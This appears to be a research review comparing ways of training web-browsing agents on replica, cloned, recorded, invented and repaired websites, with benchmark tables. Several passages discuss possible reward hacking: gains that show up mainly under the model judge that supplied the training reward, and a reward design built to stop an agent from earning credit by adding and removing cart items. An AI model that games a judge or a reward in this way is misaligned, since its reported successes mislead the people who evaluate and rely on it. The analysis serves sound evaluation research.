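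### Training on replicas compared with training on live sites

The team trained an agent, WebHarbor-4B, on 2,288 tasks from 123 of the replicas and held out the other 30 replicas, along with a fifth of the tasks on the 123.

The comparison agent is OpenWebRL-4B, which trained on 2,102 tasks across 704 live websites. Both agents started from the same checkpoint, a saved model already trained to imitate demonstrations. They also used the same learning algorithm, browser tools and type of reward (a verdict from GPT-4.1), so they differ mainly in the websites they trained on.

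| Success rate (%) | Grader | Shared checkpoint | OpenWebRL-4B (live sites) | WebHarbor-4B (replicas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, live | Model judge | 60.2 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web, live | Model judge | 47.0 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| WebArena, 226 tasks | Programs | 26.1 | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| WebArena, agent must log in | Programs | 21.2 | 16.8 | 26.1 |
| WebHarbor, 306 tasks | Programs | 29.1 | 19.7 | 30.0 |
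| WebHarbor, same tasks | Model judge | 35.5 | 25.7 | 41.5 |

Training on replicas appears to have prepared agents for live sites at least as well as training on live sites did. WebHarbor-4B's lead over OpenWebRL-4B on Online-Mind2Web is within sampling error, but its 7-point lead on WebVoyager probably isn't. The comparison isn't fully direct, because the live scores for the checkpoint and OpenWebRL-4B come from OpenWebRL's own paper, and the websites may have changed between the two sets of tests.

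The size of WebHarbor-4B's improvement over the checkpoint depends heavily on the grader. When model judges grade it on live sites, it gains 21.0 and 23.4 points. When programs grade it, it gains 2.7 and 4.9 points on WebArena and 0.9 points, or about three tasks, on the team's own replicas. On those same replica tasks, it gains 6.0 points when a model judge grades it.

Reward hacking would produce this pattern, because a model judge supplied the agent's reward in training. OpenWebRL-4B was also trained on rewards from a model judge, and its scores from the judges on live sites also rose while its scores from the programs fell.

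There are innocent explanations too. The live tasks mostly ask for information, while WebArena and the replicas include many tasks that require changing something on the site, so the agents may have improved more at finding information. The programs may also reject valid work. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, passed 86.7% of the replica tasks according to the programs and 95.4% according to the judge. The judge can inspect the site's database after each attempt, so it is unlikely to pass failed work.

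The programs and the judge differ by 11.5 points, or about 35 attempts, for WebHarbor-4B and by 6.4 points for the checkpoint. People could read the disputed attempts from both agents in a few days and find out how much of the increase consists of false successes.

The results for OpenWebRL-4B also show that training on hundreds of live websites doesn't prevent narrow learning. Its score fell by 9.4 points on the replicas, which is more than chance would easily explain. Its training tasks apparently gave it little practice with accounts and lasting changes. But it also got worse on WebArena when the software logged it in automatically, so a lack of practice at logging in can't fully explain the drop.

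### How independent the tests are

The WebHarbor team modelled its replicas on the websites in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, the two live tests in the table. It kept all 15 WebVoyager sites out of training, but all 123 training replicas copy sites from Online-Mind2Web. The team left out that benchmark's original tasks, and its own tasks are mostly quite different from them. Online-Mind2Web therefore largely tests WebHarbor-4B on new tasks on websites whose replicas it trained on.

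The agent gained 23.4 points on Online-Mind2Web and 21.0 on WebVoyager. If it had mainly learned the layouts of particular sites, it should have improved much more on Online-Mind2Web, so familiarity with the sites probably explains little of the improvement. The two tests differ in difficulty, though, which could hide a moderate effect.

Three details make the comparison less informative than it could be:

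- GPT-4.1 gave the rewards in training and also judged the WebVoyager test. A habit that fools it would raise both. Online-Mind2Web used a different model, o4-mini, but the two judges may share some weaknesses.
- The 306-task replica test has a limit of two tasks per site, so it must contain exactly two from each of the 153. That puts 246 tasks on the training replicas and only 60 on the held-out ones. Separate scores for the two groups would show directly how much the agent depends on familiar replicas, but *WebHarbor* gives only the total.
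- The live scores leave out invalid trials, such as those stopped by a CAPTCHA, and different agents can lose different tasks. Only 139 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks were valid for all three agents. On the 128 of these that ask for information, WebHarbor-4B led the checkpoint by 15.1 points, well below the 23.4 in the overall scores.

The team also ran four other agents on WebVoyager and on its replicas of the same sites. The agents scored between 4.4 and 18.8 points higher on the replicas, about 11 points on average. These replicas were not in the training set, so the differences roughly show how large the gap between replica and live scores can be without tuning on the replicas.

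*WebHarbor* attributes the difference to changing content and access restrictions on the live sites. Blocked pages probably don't explain all of it. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 10.2 points higher on the replicas than on the live sites, and its live score of 52.6% also appears among the results that exclude invalid trials. The replicas may be easier to use than the originals.

### Blocked and outdated tasks

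In WebHarbor's experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, even though that benchmark already excluded sites with strong bot defences. In WebVoyager, 22% of tasks were outdated because the websites had changed.

An outdated task, such as booking a flight for a date that has passed, is a fault in the test, and testers should leave it out because no user would ask for it. But a task on a site that blocks the agent counts as a failure in the deployment success rate, because a user might well ask for it and would get nothing.

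If 38% of tasks are blocked and WebHarbor-4B completes 70.4% of the rest, it completes about 44% of all tasks (0.62 × 70.4). The checkpoint's rate falls from 47.0% to about 29%, so the gain from training shrinks from 23.4 points to 14.5. These figures assume every agent is blocked equally often. An agent running in a user's own browser may be blocked less often than one on a research server, but no one has measured this for these agents.

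### Cloning websites automatically

WebHarbor relied on months of volunteer work. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes VeriEnv, in which a coding agent clones each site from screenshots. A clone takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average. A language model then writes about 50 tasks for the site, each with a short program that queries the site's database. The program checks that the task is possible, then supplies the correct answer for grading.

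Two small models attempted tasks on 97 of these clones. Chae and colleagues then trained the models to imitate the attempts that the programs passed. They left out any site that also appeared in their tests, so their results on Online-Mind2Web are more independent than WebHarbor's.

| Success rate (%) | WebArena-Lite before | WebArena-Lite after | Online-Mind2Web before | Online-Mind2Web after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
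| Qwen3-4B | 7.9 | 13.9 | 13.2 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 | 12.7 | 11.4 | 24.5 |

Llama's gains are well beyond chance, while Qwen's are about two standard errors each. The models improved on live sites at least as much as on WebArena, although the live scores again leave out blocked tasks, here 80 of 300 (27%).

The grading programs, called "verifiable judges", always give the same verdict on the same evidence, but people who checked a sample found that only 76% of the verdicts were right. Most of the errors arose because resetting a clone filled its database with different data, so the stored answer no longer matched the site.

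In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues cloned WebArena's sites, trained agents only on the clones and tested them on the originals. The agents improved with each round of training. They argue that the gap between simulation and reality is much smaller for websites than for robots if the clone works like the original. WebArena is a poor test of that claim because it is itself a controlled environment, with sites that never change or block an agent.

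### Recorded sites and invented sites

*WEBLICA* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making training sites. The first records the traffic between a browser and a real website and plays it back later. The agent sees the site's real pages, but the recording contains only what someone loaded while making it. The second has a coding agent invent a website for practicing a given skill, such as choosing a date, with a random business type and visual style. These sites don't copy any particular real site, but the agent in training can fill a cart or save a form on them.

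| Success rate on live sites (%) | Untrained 8B model | Trained on recorded sites | Trained on invented sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6 | 35.3 | 39.2 |
| WebTailBench (unusual tasks) | 21.8 | 30.2 | 33.5 |
| DeepShop (shopping) | 24.1 | 35.8 | 34.2 |

Agents trained on the invented sites did better on two of the three tests than those trained on the recorded sites, even though the recorded sites look exactly like the real web. The Online-Mind2Web result may overstate the advantage of the invented sites, because Kar and colleagues chose the skills by studying a model's attempts at that benchmark's tasks. They describe no such link with WebTailBench, where agents trained on the invented sites led by 3.3 points.

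The paper also comes close to the before-and-after comparison that most studies lack. It tests each model before and after all its training, both on 250 invented sites that it had never seen and on the three live benchmarks. The last column shows how much more the success rate rose on invented sites than on live ones:

| Success rate (%) | Invented sites, before and after | Live average, before and after | Growth of the gap (points) |
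|---|---|---|---|
| 2B model | 30.0 to 50.1 | 8.3 to 19.7 | 8.7 |
| 4B model | 51.6 to 64.2 | 18.8 to 28.9 | 2.4 |
| 8B model | 56.9 to 70.6 | 24.8 to 35.6 | 2.9 |

The gap between invented and live sites grew for all three models, but most of the improvement carried over to live sites. The success rate on live sites also rose as a proportion of the rate on invented sites, from 44% to 50% for the 8B model. These results show little sign of overfitting to invented sites. However, training began with imitation of successful attempts at tasks from real websites, so the live gain can't all be attributed to the invented sites.

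### Repairing broken training sites

Replicas and invented sites can contain tasks that no agent could complete. For *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues had a language model generate 500 websites and found that only 48.6% of the tasks were possible. In one example, a shop had no link to its cart, and the "Add to cart" button changed the page without putting anything in the cart. An agent that does everything right on such a site still gets no reward.

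The researchers' system checks each site with ordinary programs and four language-model reviewers, then repairs the most important faults first. This raised the share of tasks that can be completed to 94.8%. When they replayed a sample of tasks by hand, 91.7% worked.

They also replaced the single reward at the end of a task with partial credit. If Ψ is the weighted share of required conditions that the site's state currently meets, the reward for each step is

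r = (1 if the task is complete) + 0.5(Ψ_after − Ψ_before) − 0.2(1 if the site rejects the update) − 0.01.

The middle term makes partial credit harder to exploit. An agent that adds an item to the cart and then removes it gains and loses the same amount, so it can't earn more by repeating the cycle. Partial progress is worth at most 0.5 in total, while finishing the task adds 1.

Zhang and colleagues trained a very small policy, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and tested it on three existing benchmarks without further training:

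| Success rate (%) | WebArena, 180 tasks | WebShop | MiniWoB++ (small practice pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unrepaired sites | 12.4 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Repaired sites, reward only at the end | 14.7 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Repaired sites, partial credit | 18.6 | 43.8 | 55.4 |
| Total gain (points) | 6.2 | 14.2 | 16.5 |

The total gain comes from both the repairs and the partial credit. Judging by the middle row, the repairs alone probably added 2.3, 7.6 and 9.6 points. The 2.3-point gain on WebArena is within the paper's margin of error.

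Zhang and colleagues point out that the absolute gains were largest on WebShop and MiniWoB++, which resemble the training sites more than WebArena does. Relative to the starting scores, however, the gains were 48% on WebShop, 42% on MiniWoB++ and 50% on WebArena. The policy started with far fewer successes on WebArena, so the smaller absolute gain there is weak evidence that similarity mattered. None of the three tests used live websites.

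### Number of sites, fidelity and grading

In all of these studies, agents that practised on imitation sites did better on websites they had never used. The results differ on how many sites an agent needs. Chae and colleagues found that scores generally rose as they added clones, but each clone also added about 50 new tasks, so the improvement could come from more practice rather than more variety. WebHarbor-4B beat OpenWebRL-4B after training on about a sixth as many sites. A controlled test would spread the same number of tasks over 10, 30 and 100 sites, as the CoinRun researchers did when they varied the number of levels but kept the amount of training constant.

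Fidelity covers both how a site looks and how it works, and there is stronger evidence that the second matters. Repairing broken sites helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, while exact copies of real pages gave no consistent advantage in Kar and colleagues'. However, the recorded and invented sites in the latter also differed in their tasks and in what an agent could do on them, so the comparison doesn't isolate appearance. The WebHarbor team put great effort into realistic images and layouts, and could test whether these help by training a second agent on the same replicas with plain pages.

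No study has isolated the effect of reliable grading either. Chae and colleagues report larger and steadier gains than those from an earlier method that used model judges, but the two methods also differed in their tasks and training sites. Zhang and colleagues varied how often the agent received a reward, but used the same kind of program to check the site's state in both cases. Kar and colleagues used only a model judge, and it agreed with people 88% of the time.

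The WebHarbor team is best placed to run the missing experiment on how much the choice of grader matters. It has a grading program for every task, but during training it only logged the programs' results and did not use them as the reward. It could train a second agent from the same checkpoint on the same tasks, with those programs supplying the reward, and compare the two agents. People would have to grade the final test, since a program or a model judge might favour the agent trained on its scores.
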